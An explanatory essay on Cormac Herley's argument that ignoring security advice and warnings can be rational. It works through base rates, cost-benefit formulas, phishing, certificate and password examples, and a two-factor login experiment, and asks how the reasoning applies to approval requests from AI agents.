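# The cost-benefit argument for ignoring security warnings, and whether it covers approval requests from AI agents

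## What a warning costs and what it can save

Banks and employers tell people which links to avoid and how to choose a password, and software interrupts them when something looks dangerous. People ignore much of this. Cormac Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ignoring the advice makes economic sense, because following it is a greater burden on users than the attacks would be. Specialists had long treated the neglect as a failing to correct. The same issue now arises with AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out tasks such as editing files or filling in web forms. Many agents ask permission before they act, and someone who works with one all day answers many requests, mostly for harmless actions. Whether it makes sense to read each request carefully depends on how often the answer should be no, how much harm a mistake would do,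 and how long the reading takes.

### Advice, warnings and approval requests

Security advice is a standing instruction to behave safely, such as the advice to read the web address before logging in. The user should notice if a digit 1 replaces the last letter of "PayPal". The user should also know that the right-hand end of a site's name shows who controls it, so the word "paypal" further to the left doesn't prove that PayPal runs the site. No message appears at the moment of danger, so the user has to remember the advice at every login. Everybody therefore spends effort on it every day, including the large majority whom no attacker ever reaches.

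Software shows a warning when it detects a possible danger, and the user can heed or dismiss it. According to Google's *Manage warnings about unsafe sites*, the Chrome browser may show a red "Dangerous site" page when someone tries to visit a site associated with malware or phishing (using fake pages to collect passwords). Google recommends turning back, but the user can open the details on the warning page and still choose to visit the site.

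An approval request is a question that an AI agent asks its user before taking an action. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the browsing agent Gemini in Chrome aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a communication, submits a web form or schedules an event. Programmers get such requests far more often. An example in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command the agent would run, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes, no, or yes with no further questions about the same command.

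Warnings and approval requests have different triggers, which affects the cost-benefit calculation. Chrome shows its red page when there is some evidence that the site is bad. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval when a command is of a type that could change something, and it runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder, without asking. A request to run the tests therefore doesn't mean that particular command is suspicious. Harmful actions may be hardly more common among approval requests than among all the agent's actions that could alter a file or a system.

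People who have approved many harmless requests are likely to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. One way to avoid this is an action classifier, a model that checks each of an agent's actions and allows or blocks it without asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several of the company's plans would use a classifier by default from August 2026.

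### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms

A false positive is a warning or request about something harmless. The base rate is the share of all cases, before any check, that are harmful. When the base rate is low, most alarms from even a very accurate detector are false positives, and nearly everyone underestimates this effect. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) introduced it to security engineers with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. The same calculation applies to a detector of attacks.

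Suppose the detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, and that 1 case in 10,000 is an attack. A million cases then divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All cases | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are correct, which is slightly less than 1 in 100. The detector rarely flags a harmless case, but there are almost ten thousand harmless cases for each attack, so false alarms far outnumber correct ones. Only one of the nearly one million unflagged cases is an attack, so the absence of an alarm is excellent evidence of safety.

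The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Write b for the base rate, d for the share of attacks that the detector flags, and f for the share of harmless cases that it flags. The share of alarms that are right is then

b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

When the base rate b is this small, the share of alarms that are correct depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate f. Catching every attack instead of 99% of them would raise that share only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 9%, and cutting f to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%.

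Axelsson's intrusion detection example was harsher than the medical one. He imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, which makes the base rate 2 in 100,000. He assumed these figures because reliable counts of real intrusions were hard to get. Even a detector that missed nothing could raise false alarms on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be genuine. He also assumed that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. He based this on research on plant control, in settings such as power stations and steel mills, because nobody had yet run the experiment with intrusion alarms.

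Writers on the subject use "false positives" for two different fractions, which can be far apart even for the same detector. Anthropic's false positive rate for its classifier is the share of benign actions that the classifier blocks, which corresponds to the 1% in the example above. When Herley writes that practically 100% of browser warnings about faulty site certificates are false positives, he means the share of warnings that are mistaken, which is 99% in the example.

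### When checking pays

It is tempting to conclude that anyone who faces alarms that are wrong 99 times in 100 should ignore them. This doesn't follow, because a rare harm can be large and a check can be cheap. Checking pays when

p × e × H > c + w.

In this rule, p is the chance that the flagged thing is harmful, e is the share of harmful cases that the reviewer stops (the catch rate), and H is the loss if a harmful case goes through. The cost of checking, mostly time, is c, and w is the expected cost of stopping something harmless, such as abandoning a genuine website.

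The rule comes from comparing two policies. A person who ignores every alarm has an expected loss of p × H per alarm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A person who checks every alarm loses c to each check, an average of w to needless refusals, and an average of p × (1 − e) × H to the harmful cases the check misses. Checking is better when c + w + p × (1 − e) × H is less than p × H, and subtracting p × (1 − e) × H from both sides gives the inequality above. In Herley's shorter version, advice does more harm than good unless the burden of following it is less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in a user's chance of becoming a victim. His Δp corresponds to p × e, and his burden includes the needless refusals that w counts separately.

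Suppose a customer is about to log in to a bank, and reading the address carefully takes 10 seconds. Suppose also that a careful reader spots half of all fake pages but occasionally turns away from a real one, which wastes an average of 3 seconds per check. A stolen account takes ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, to sort out, the clean-up time Herley assumes in his own examples. The right-hand side of the rule is therefore 10 + 3 = 13 seconds.

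If the customer checks every login page, and 1 in 10,000 is fake, each check saves 0.0001 × 0.5 × 36,000, or 1.8 seconds, on average. The check takes 13 seconds, so the customer does better to skip it.

Now suppose the customer checks only the pages that the detector from the table flags. The chance that a flagged page is fake is about 0.98%, so the left-hand side becomes 0.0098 × 0.5 × 36,000, or roughly 176 seconds. The right-hand side is still 13 seconds, so the expected saving is more than thirteen times as large, even though 99 alarms in 100 are false. The two sides are equal at the break-even rate, (c + w) ÷ (e × H), which is about 1 fake page in 1,400. Spending ten seconds on each alarm would therefore still be worthwhile with a considerably worse detector.

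The catch rate, which measures the reviewer's performance rather than the detector's, is not guaranteed to be one half. A user who clicks "yes" without reading reduces both c and e almost to zero, so the message wastes little time but prevents almost nothing. Closer reading raises both. The catch rate can also fall because earlier alarms were false. Attackers understood this weakness long before computers were common. Axelsson cites a 1948 source that advises tackling a building's alarm system during normal operations, when the staff are used to false alarms and likely to be lax if it goes off.

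### Whose costs, and whose calculation

People who say that ignoring warnings is rational may mean that it is best for the user, that it is best for everyone, or that users do it because they have weighed the costs. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true even if another is false.

The best choice for the user depends only on the user's own losses. Suppose the bank in the example refunds stolen money and handles most of the clean-up, so that a victim loses fifteen minutes instead of ten hours. H drops to 900 seconds. Checking a flagged page then saves the customer about 4 seconds on average but takes 13, so clicking past the warning is in the customer's own interest.

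A calculation for everyone still has to include the bank's loss. Economists use the word externality for a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who makes the decision. A careless customer can leave the bank with a loss, and a bank that issues advice freely takes up the time of customers whom nobody was going to attack. Herley's table of who bears the harm from online fraud lists banks, which lose money and reputation; victims, who lose effort and may lose money; and people who never become victims but spend effort following security advice. Because the figures for any one person are hard to estimate, he reasonably does most of his sums over the whole population of users. But even when a piece of advice isn't worth following for the population as a whole, users with much more to lose than the average can still gain by following it.

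Adding up the time that warnings take can't explain why users ignore them, because that is a question of psychology. Herley holds that users perform "an implicit cost/benefit calculation". The leading rival explanation is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message the more often they see it. A user who has weighed the costs and one who has stopped paying attention will both dismiss a worthless warning, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. But if warnings become more accurate or the possible loss grows, the first user should start reading them again, provided they learn of the change, while the second may keep dismissing them. Experiments that vary the risk or the effort can therefore help explain the behavior in a way that counts of ignored warnings cannot.

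Before 2009, specialists mostly offered other explanations for why users ignored security advice. Herley describes a traditional view that users were hopelessly lazy, and a saying in the field that they would choose dancing pigs over security every time. Researchers who studied the usability of security tools were more sympathetic and recommended easier tools and better education. Herley cites a 1999 study by Anne Adams and Angela Sasse, which found that low motivation and a poor understanding of the threats led people to get around password rules. More explanation seemed to be the solution to poor understanding, so the amount of advice grew. By the time Herley wrote, the US government's computer emergency team was offering the public 51 security tips, each with at least a full page of text.

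Supporters of both views mostly assumed that the advice was worth following. In the terms of the rule, they asked whether p × e × H was greater than zero, a test that almost any precaution can pass, and gave little thought to c. Some researchers did consider costs. Herley credits a 2007 paper, which he co-wrote, with the first detailed look at the costs and benefits of passwords. He credits Beautement, Sasse and Wonham with introducing the "compliance budget" in 2008, the idea that users and organisations have a limited capacity to follow new instructions. In his own paper, Herley went further and put a price on the time of every adult online in the United States.

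## The case that ignoring most warnings is rational

Following security advice takes everyone time every day, while an attack harms a few people once. Herley uses this difference to set a limit on how long advice should take. He imagines an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clean up. Averaged over all users, that is 6 minutes a year, or 0.98 seconds a day. If following the advice takes each user longer than that, it uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

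This bound is useful because it doesn't depend on how well the advice works. Hardly anyone knows how many attacks a given precaution prevents, but the total damage is easier to estimate, and extra precautions can't save more than that. Herley in effect sets the catch rate e to 1 in the rule for when checking is worthwhile, then asks whether the cost is still too high. If it is, the advice would also fail at any realistic catch rate.

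Today's losses put a bound on what extra care could save, but not on how much losses would rise if everyone stopped being careful, because many people already take some care. Herley partly answers this, at least for passwords, by saying that the vast majority of users already ignore the advice about strength and reuse "without apparent ill effect".

### What an hour of everyone's time is worth

Most published estimates of online crime are in dollars, so Herley put a dollar value on users' time. He used twice the US minimum wage of $7.25, or $14.50 an hour, and multiplied it by the roughly 180 million adults online in the United States. At that rate, an hour from each of them is worth $2.6 billion, and a minute a day from each is worth $15.9 billion a year. He suggests that security specialists think of the user as "a professional who bills at $2.6 billion per hour". He doesn't explain why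 he doubled the minimum wage, but the choice affects only his comparisons of time with money, because the wage cancels out when he compares time spent on advice with time spent on clean-up.

The "externalities" in his title are scattered costs like these, and his clearest example is spam. Researchers had followed a campaign of 350 million spam messages that produced $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took the recipient 2 seconds, the recipients together lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000, or ten times the spammer's sales. The spammer had no reason to care about that loss, and people who write security advice are in a similar position.

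### Reading addresses to avoid phishing

The advice on reading web addresses grew more complicated as attackers adapted to it. Early phishing pages often had bare numeric addresses, so experts told users to distrust those. Attackers then switched to misspelled and misplaced names, and users had to learn a new rule each time. The rules also had exceptions, such as the Bank of Ireland's online banking site, which was called 365online. Even a user who learned every rule could recognise only some bad addresses, because no rule for reading addresses can guarantee that a site is genuine.

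Herley estimates the value of this effort in two ways, the first in money. He put US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. If users bore the whole loss, and if reading addresses prevented all of it, the advice would be worth 33 cents a year to each of them. Herley converts this to 2.6 minutes of time at the minimum wage, although the division gives nearly 2.8. Elsewhere he values time at twice the minimum wage, $14.50 an hour, and at that rate 33 cents is equivalent to only about 1.4 minutes.

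The other estimate measures both the harm and the effort in time. Each year 0.37% of users fell victim to phishing, and Herley assumed that each victim lost 10 hours. The expected clean-up time is 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or 2.22 minutes per user per year. Reading web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, which is 164 times as long. In dollars, the clean-up costs the population $96 million a year and the reading costs $15.9 billion.

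He also says advice that only halves the risk must take less than 0.36 seconds a day to be beneficial, but his calculation omits the halving. The correct limit is about 0.18 seconds, so the error makes the advice look better than it should.

These inputs vary a lot in quality.

| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who type a password at a phishing site in a year | 0.37% | Two measurements |
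| Clean-up time per victim | 10 hours | Assumed |
| Yearly US phishing losses | $60 million | Measured rate, assumed share of successful thefts, survey median |
| Value of an hour | $14.50 or $7.25 | Assumed multiple of the minimum wage |
| Time spent reading addresses | 1 minute a day | Assumed |

The victim rate is the best-supported figure. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) bases it on two independent measurements. One came from Herley and Florêncio's earlier study of 436,000 users of a browser toolbar. Over three weeks, 101 of them typed a previously used password into a site on a phishing blacklist, which corresponds to 0.4% a year. The other came from Moore and Clayton, who estimated about 9,300 phishing sites in a year with some 30 victims each, and doubled the result to allow for a large gang they had left out. That makes about 560,000 victims, or 0.34% of 165 million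 people online. The close agreement is good evidence that the rate was roughly right at the time.

But both measurements count everyone who typed in a password, whether or not they lost anything. Some thieves lose their site before they can collect the passwords, some users notice and change theirs, and some banks stop the transfer. Herley and Florêncio guessed that half of these users had an account compromised. Herley's 2009 calculation assumes that all of them lose the full 10 hours, which favors the advice. If only half of them lose that time, the expected clean-up time falls to 1.11 minutes a year and the ratio of 164 doubles.

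The dollar figure is much less reliable. Herley and Florêncio multiplied their estimated number of compromised users by $200, the median loss in a 2007 survey by the research firm Gartner. The mean loss in the same survey was $886, but they distrusted it because one or two reports of huge losses can dominate a mean. In a Federal Trade Commission survey on identity theft, including a single doubtful claim of $485,000 would have raised the estimated national loss from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. This is a good reason to doubt the mean, but multiplying the median by the number of victims is also unreliable, because it leaves out most of the damage if a few people really do suffer large losses. Using the mean would raise the total to about $270 million, or $1.50 per adult. Herley and Florêncio said their estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

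Herley rejected Gartner's estimate of phishing losses, which was roughly $3 billion, or about fifty times higher than the one he used. Even on Gartner's figure, a minute a day from every adult would cost $15.9 billion, five times as much as all the phishing in the country. Ten seconds a day would cost about $2.6 billion, which would be worthwhile on Gartner's figure if it stopped nearly all phishing. The case against a ten-second check therefore depends on which loss estimate is right.

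Nobody measured the figure of one minute a day, but the time comparison doesn't depend on it. A two-second glance each day adds up to 12 minutes a year, more than five times the expected clean-up time. A full minute a day would break even only if each victim lost about 1,640 hours, which is most of a working year.

### Certificate errors

Warnings take up users' time only when they appear, so the argument about a daily burden doesn't apply to them. Herley instead argues that one common type of warning was almost always a false alarm.

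When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the website presents a certificate, a digitally signed statement that links the site's name to its encryption key. The certificate is meant to prevent man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone who controls part of the network poses as the site. The browser shows a certificate error if the certificate has expired, if it names a different site, or if the site's owner, rather than a recognised authority, signed it. Any of these could be a sign of an attack, but they are also common mistakes by people who run legitimate sites.

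Browser makers had worked hard to make certificate errors difficult to ignore. In Firefox 3, a user who wanted to continue had to get past two pages of warnings, fetch and view the certificate, and then add an exception. Yet Herley knew of "no evidence of a single user being saved from harm by a certificate error", so he counted practically all such errors as false positives.

His main evidence was that phishing sites reported to PhishTank, a public list, hardly ever used certificates, and the few that did had valid ones. He found that sites hosting malicious software hardly ever used certificates either. Attackers did without them because an unencrypted site produced no certificate error, and studies had found that few users noticed a missing padlock symbol. An attacker who used a faulty certificate would have set off a full-page warning and gained nothing.

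Even an attacker on the network could often avoid triggering the warning. Someone who types PayPal's address without "https://" first sends an unencrypted request, which PayPal redirects to its secure site. An attacker can intercept that first request and send the user to a lookalike site with a valid certificate for its own name. Of the six ways Herley lists of getting to PayPal, only typing the full "https://" address and using a bookmark of it are safe from this attack. He cites evidence that few people did either.

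Heeding certificate warnings is a waste of time if the chance p that a warning is right is zero, because p × e × H is then zero however large the possible loss. But even a very small p can make heeding them worthwhile. Suppose that heeding a warning takes a minute, that the victim of a real interception loses 10 hours, and that heeding the warning always prevents that loss. Heeding warnings then breaks even if 1 in 600 is right. Ignoring them makes sense only if more than 99.8% are false, and Herley had no count of warnings that could establish this. A list of phishing sites is also a poor place to look for man-in-the-middle attacks, because they leave no fake site to report. Certificate warnings have revealed some of these attacks.

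Deterrence also complicates the figure. Herley himself says attackers stayed away from faulty certificates because they feared the warning, so the lack of correct warnings is partly a result of having warnings. If every user clicked through, attackers would have less reason to avoid faulty certificates. Herley says browsers can't dispense with certificates even if all the errors are false positives, but he objects to the effort users have to spend on them.

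### Passwords and refunds

Websites typically gave users seven rules about passwords. Herley compared most of them with the attacks they might prevent.

| Rule | When it helps | Why the benefit is small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make it long, mix the characters, avoid dictionary words | An attacker can make unlimited guesses offline | If the site locks the account after several wrong guesses, a six-digit PIN is enough |
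| Don't write it down | Someone nearby can get at the paper | An anonymous attacker on the internet can't look in a wallet |
| Change it often | A thief waits weeks before using a stolen password | Most of the effort is wasted if thieves act quickly |
| Use a different one for each site | A thief steals it at one site and knows the username at another | The user has 3.9 times as many passwords to manage |

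The seventh rule, against sharing a password with anyone, gets no separate assessment. The rules about strength, writing down and sharing don't help against phishing or a keylogger, a program that records what the user types, because the thief gets the password however good it is. The figure of 3.9 is an estimate from an earlier study by Herley and his colleague Dinei Florêncio, in which the average user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords. According to Microsoft's *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011), that study covered half a million people and led Herley to his later argument. When he presented the study in 2007, the security experts in the audience laughed at every slide that showed poor password habits, and he began to suspect that the experts were out of touch, not the users.

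Herley found no data on how often attackers guessed passwords at sites that lock accounts, so he used all fraud at PayPal as an upper limit. He quotes the company's security chief as putting total fraud at "forty-one basis points", or 0.41%, but then writes 0.49%. He treats the 0.49% as a share of PayPal's revenue and gets $8.8 million, or about 13 cents for each of 70 million active users. On that basis, following security advice should take each user no more than about a minute a year. Correcting only the percentage would lower the loss per user to about 10 cents.

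Herley's use of revenue is a bigger problem. In the interview he cites, Computer Weekly's *PayPal security measures help stamp out fraud*, PayPal's security chief, Michael Barrett, didn't say what the 41 basis points were a share of, but he compared them with the rates at credit card companies. Glenbrook's *A Look at PayPal’s Q3 2008 Financial Results* (2008) lists a loss rate of 29 basis points alongside PayPal's payment volume. Both suggest that the percentage is a share of the money people send through PayPal, which is far more than the fees PayPal earns. PayPal reported $60 billion in payments for 2008, and 0.41% of that is $246 million, 28 times Herley's figure.

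The limit then becomes about $3.50 per user a year, which is 29 minutes at the minimum wage, or a little under 5 seconds a day. That amount still includes every type of fraud, and Barrett said phishing wasn't very high on the list, so better password habits could have prevented only some of it. Following all seven rules at 25 sites would probably still have taken longer than it was worth, but by a much smaller margin than with Herley's one minute a year.

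Users didn't bear most of these losses anyway. The Federal Reserve Board's Regulation E, which covers unauthorised transfers other than those by check or credit card, limits a US bank customer's liability to $50 if the customer reports the loss within two days of discovering it. Negligence doesn't raise the limit, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. Some banks promised more, and Wells Fargo guaranteed to cover 100% of the money taken. Herley concludes that users are right to reject extra effort that mainly saves the banks money. Victims still spend hours sorting out the theft, though, so refunds don't affect the comparison of 2.22 minutes with 365.

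Banks also have to consider the indirect costs of their own security rules. Wells Fargo had 48 million customers, and Herley cites an estimate of $10 for each staff-assisted password reset. If a tenth of the customers needed one, the bank would spend $48 million, nearly as much as his estimate of phishing losses nationwide.

### Worst cases and averages

Herley argues that experts kept giving advice that failed these simple calculations because they thought about the worst case, while users responded to what usually happened. In the worst case, a user who ignores a certificate error loses money to an attacker and spends days recovering, but on average the user sees a few annoying pages and carries on. If a fraction p of users fall victim in a year, the worst-case harm is 1/p times the average harm. For phishing this factor is 270, because a victim loses 10 hours and the average user loses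 2.22 minutes.

Averages are a fair guide when the loss is 10 hours of someone's time. They work less well when the loss would ruin a person, because people can reasonably pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin, as they do when they insure a house. Refunds also matter to the argument because they protect bank customers from ruinous losses.

Experts accepted any advice with some benefit, partly because they confused worst cases with averages, whereas Herley wanted the benefit to exceed the burden on users. Phishing advice that halves the risk saves the average user 1.11 minutes a year, so it does more harm than good if following it takes longer than that. If it takes more than 2.22 minutes, it does more harm than phishing itself. Herley thought this was true of much security advice, and that only people's habit of ignoring it prevented the harm.

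He goes further and claims, with weaker support, that users understand the risks better than experts do. Dark Reading's *End Users Buck Security Advice For Economic Reasons* quotes him as saying that warnings against driving after six beers have data behind them, whereas advice to choose an eight-character password doesn't. But without that data, he also can't show that users have judged the risk correctly. Users know from experience that they have ignored many warnings without harm, but if a threat affects 1 person in 300 each year, most people would have that experience whether or not a precaution was worthwhile.

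### What he did not conclude

Herley is more cautious than his paper's title suggests. He says that much of the advice, perhaps most of it, is beneficial, and that strong passwords are better than weak ones. He objects that the benefit takes too much effort to get. In a closing note, he tells readers not to take the paper as encouragement to ignore security policies or advice.

Some readers took a stronger message from Herley's paper. Communications of the ACM, in *Should people follow the security advice we give them?*, answered no and attributed that answer to the paper. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2009), in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*, welcomed the argument and said it "sounds like me". In a debate in SC Magazine, Herley's opponent argued instead that employees neglect security advice because they believe security isn't their job. If that is right, they wouldn't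 necessarily follow the advice even if it took less effort.

Herley wanted experts to give better advice, and less of it. He asked for an estimate of how many people each attack harms before anyone writes advice about it, and he asked experts to withdraw old advice and rank the rest. He also favored teaching only the people at risk. One program he praised replaced known phishing pages with a short lesson, so only people who had followed a phishing link spent time on it.

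### The later papers

Herley (2014), in *More is Not the Answer*, argued that anyone who asks for more of users' attention should show that the benefit exceeds the cost instead of assuming it. He pointed out that websites and advertisers already compete hard for attention, so there is no unused supply for security to draw on. Small demands also become large at the scale of the internet. If 2 billion people each spend 5 seconds typing passwords, they use up 1,389 working years every day.

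He also subtly changed his defense of users. In 2009 he had argued that they were right about the costs and benefits. In 2014 he still thought most of the evidence supported them, but he allowed that they might be wrong and said it hardly mattered. Where nobody can force people to comply, they decide for themselves, and a security system that relies on more effort than they will give will fail. This version of the argument doesn't depend on an estimate of phishing losses, but it supports only a claim about what designers can expect of users, which is weaker than the claim that users are choosing well.

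Herley returned to certificate warnings as an example of unsupported advice. He wrote that experts still told users to turn back, despite having no evidence on how often the warnings were right or what correct and false warnings cost. He also noted that a browser shows the same warnings to someone reading the news and someone controlling important machinery, although the possible losses differ by orders of magnitude.

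He proposed making advice "effort-neutral". In keeping with the idea of a compliance budget, he thought anyone who asks users to do something new should also tell them what they can stop doing. He also wanted engineers to solve problems on their own side before asking users to do more. For example, if a company protects its file of stored passwords properly, its customers don't need passwords strong enough to survive the theft of that file.

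Two years later, Herley (2016) gave one reason why useless advice tends to survive in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. People can observe a security failure, but they can never observe that something is secure, because an attack might still come. To refute an expert's claim that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure, someone would have to produce a shorter password that is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't refute the claim, since an attacker might guess the password tomorrow. Observation can therefore justify adding a rule after a new attack but never removing one.

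Even the milder claim that a measure improves security is hard to disprove. If researchers compare people who follow the measure with people who don't and find no difference, a defender of the measure has several replies. The measure may be a backup that helps only when the main defense fails, as lifeboats help only when the ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of people for several years to detect any effect. Herley proposes that experts state in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, so that finding no difference would count against it.

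This difficulty also explains why some of Herley's 2009 calculations are stronger than others. For phishing, he could measure how many people fell victim and use the total harm as an upper limit on the benefit of any advice, without knowing what particular advice achieved. He had no such count for password rules, so he had to use PayPal's figure for all fraud.

Herley acknowledges that unfalsifiable advice may still have value. But nobody finds out whether it does, so rules accumulate and users can't tell which matter most. Together, the rules can become impossible to follow. For example, a person with 100 accounts and a different random password of moderate strength for each would have to remember as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi contain.

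Later research supports him on the amount of advice and its lack of ranking. Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, identified 374 different recommendations. PortSwigger's *Proof that bombarding users with too much* reports that they came from 1,264 documents, and that 1,586 users and 41 professionals assessed them. The advice was reasonably practical and easy to understand, but it mostly lacked guidance on what to do first.

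## The case that people weigh security costs only in part

Herley's calculations total costs and losses across a population, so they can't show how any one user decides. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, studied individual decisions by giving people a small account to look after and telling them how likely they were to lose the money. They concluded that people respond to risks and costs but often don't choose what is best for them. Economists call this bounded rationality, a middle ground between calculating correctly and always choosing entertainment ("dancing pigs") over security.

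### A bank account with known risks

The researchers built a website that worked like an online bank and recruited 150 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The first round lasted five days, and 125 workers finished it. After a five-day break, 107 of them completed a second round with a new account. Some participants started with $5 and had to log in every day to keep it. Others started with $1 and could earn another dollar a day, up to $5. Participants received their final balance.

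At sign-up, the site told each participant that the risk of a hacker emptying their account was 1%, 20% or 50%. Participants knew the hackers weren't real, and a script picked the victims at random. The site then offered two-factor login, which asks for a code from a text message as well as a password, and said it would stop either 50% or 90% of attacks.

Redmiles and colleagues timed how long two-factor login took and valued the time at $4.97 an hour, their estimate of the average Mechanical Turk wage. They called a choice utility-optimal if it left the participant better off on average, so accepting two-factor login was optimal when the expected saving was greater than the value of the time it took. This is the same rule as for checking a warning, with the stated risk as p, the protection as e and $5 as H.

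| Stated risk | Share of attacks stopped | Expected saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50% | 2.5 cents |
| 1% | 90% | 4.5 cents |
| 20% | 50% | 50 cents |
| 50% | 50% | $1.25 |
| 50% | 90% | $2.25 |

The paper's totals imply that two-factor login cost the average user about 6.5 cents to set up and 3.9 cents per login, for a total of 26 cents over five days. At that price, it was clearly worth having at a 50% risk but not at 1%.

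### How well people chose

The share of participants who made the optimal choice rose with the risk and from one round to the next.

| | Lowest risk | Medium risk | Highest risk | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round one | 33% | 48% | 63% | 48% |
| Round two | 46% | 58% | 75% | 58% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its introduction gives higher figures for medium risk, 58% in round one and 69% in round two. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson's *Poster: Do Users Make Rational Security Decisions?* (2018) matches the results section. The introduction's 69% may cover only some participants, because the poster gives 69% as the second-round score at medium risk for people who had accepted two-factor login.

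Participants had only two options, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The first-round score of 48% is no better than that. In round two, about 62 of the 107 participants made the optimal choice, and random guessing would produce a result at least that good about one time in sixteen. The scores alone are therefore weak evidence that people were calculating.

The finding that people chose better at higher risk is also weak evidence that the risk affected their choices. At the lowest risk, the right choice was to decline, but only 33% did and 67% accepted. At the highest risk, the right choice was to accept, and 63% did. People who ignored the stated risk would have scored almost the same. Round two is better evidence that the risk mattered, because 54% accepted at the lowest risk and 75% at the highest.

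The first-round scores are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In the researchers' statistical model of round one, people were more likely to accept when the stated risk was higher. But only 51% of participants accepted in that round. If about two-thirds accepted at both low and high risk, well under half must have accepted at medium risk, so acceptance didn't rise steadily with risk. The scores are therefore not a safe basis for saying that people erred mainly towards too much protection or too little.

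Some participants accepted protection that was not worth their time, and others made the much more expensive mistake of declining protection that was. Accepting at a 1% risk with 50% protection wasted about 23 cents' worth of time, while declining at a 50% risk with 90% protection cost about $2 on average. More than a third of the participants at the highest risk declined.

The scoring depends on debatable assumptions. The researchers had no times for people who declined two-factor login, so they assumed it would have cost them twice the average, or about 52 cents. In the settings with a 20% risk, the expected saving was 50 cents, so a slightly lower assumed cost would change the score for those refusals from right to wrong. The paper also says that the script drew a random number for each participant every evening, but the formula counts the stated risk only once. If a 20% risk applied on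 each of five evenings, an unprotected participant would have had a 67% chance of losing the money, and protection would have been worth more than twice what the formula gives.

### Sticking with the first choice

A participant's choice in round one was the best predictor of their choice in round two. The odds of accepting were 83 times higher for people who had accepted the first time, although the plausible range is wide, from 21 to 326, because there were so few participants. The first choice alone explained about 35% of the variation in second-round choices. Adding the time each person had taken to sign up and log in raised this to 52%, and adding the new risks and conditions raised it to 61%.

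Redmiles and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stick with a first decision. Each participant's new setting was random, so someone weighing the stated numbers should often have switched. But a stable preference that the formula leaves out would produce the same pattern. For example, two-factor login required a phone number, and someone who dislikes giving one to an unfamiliar website would refuse both times.

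The way the researchers presented the money also affected participants' choices. In round one, the odds of accepting two-factor login were 2.3 times as high for participants who already had $5 as for those who had to earn it. The researchers attribute this to the endowment effect, in which people value something more once they own it. Sound reasoning could also explain some of the difference, because a hacker who struck on the second day would take $5 from participants who already had it but only a dollar or two from those still earning it.

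The experiment does not support another of the paper's conclusions. People with weak passwords were no more likely to accept two-factor login than people with strong ones, and Redmiles and colleagues take this as a sign that users struggle to recognise less obvious risks. But the script selected victims regardless of their passwords, so participants were right to leave password strength out of the decision.

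The best-supported result is that people took some account of the numbers they were shown, but their earlier choice had more influence. The experiment also made the decision unusually easy, since real users rarely know the chance of an attack or how much a precaution would reduce it.

### Who should use two-factor login

Redmiles and colleagues then used their measured times to estimate what would happen if Mechanical Turk offered two-factor login to its workers. They assumed that a quarter of the workers had a 20% chance of being hacked each year and the rest a 1% chance. They also assumed that a hacker would take a week's earnings and that two-factor login would stop half of the attacks. Weekly earnings ranged from $741 for people who lived on this work to $52 for the 53% who earned very little from it.

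If all the workers used two-factor login, every 1,000 of them would spend $275 worth of time a week to avoid $148 in losses, a net loss that the paper gives as $126. If only those who stood to gain used it, they would spend $32 worth of time and avoid $128 in losses, for a net gain of $96. If nobody used it, there would be no gain or loss compared with the present.

These totals count the setup cost of two-factor login every week, although a worker sets it up only once. The $128 also seems to include savings for the lowest earners at high risk, while the $32 leaves out their costs. The conclusion would still hold if both errors were corrected, but the loss from universal use would fall by about half, to about $63, and the gain from selective use would change to about $91.

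The risk levels were arbitrary, as the researchers say, so the differences between workers are more informative than the totals. Someone who keeps $741 in the account and logs in daily gains from two-factor login once the yearly risk of a hack reaches about 4.9%, while for someone with $52 the risk has to reach 68%. These thresholds count only stolen money. Adding Herley's figure of ten hours for clean-up, worth about $50 at the same wage, would nearly double the lowest earners' loss and roughly halve their threshold.

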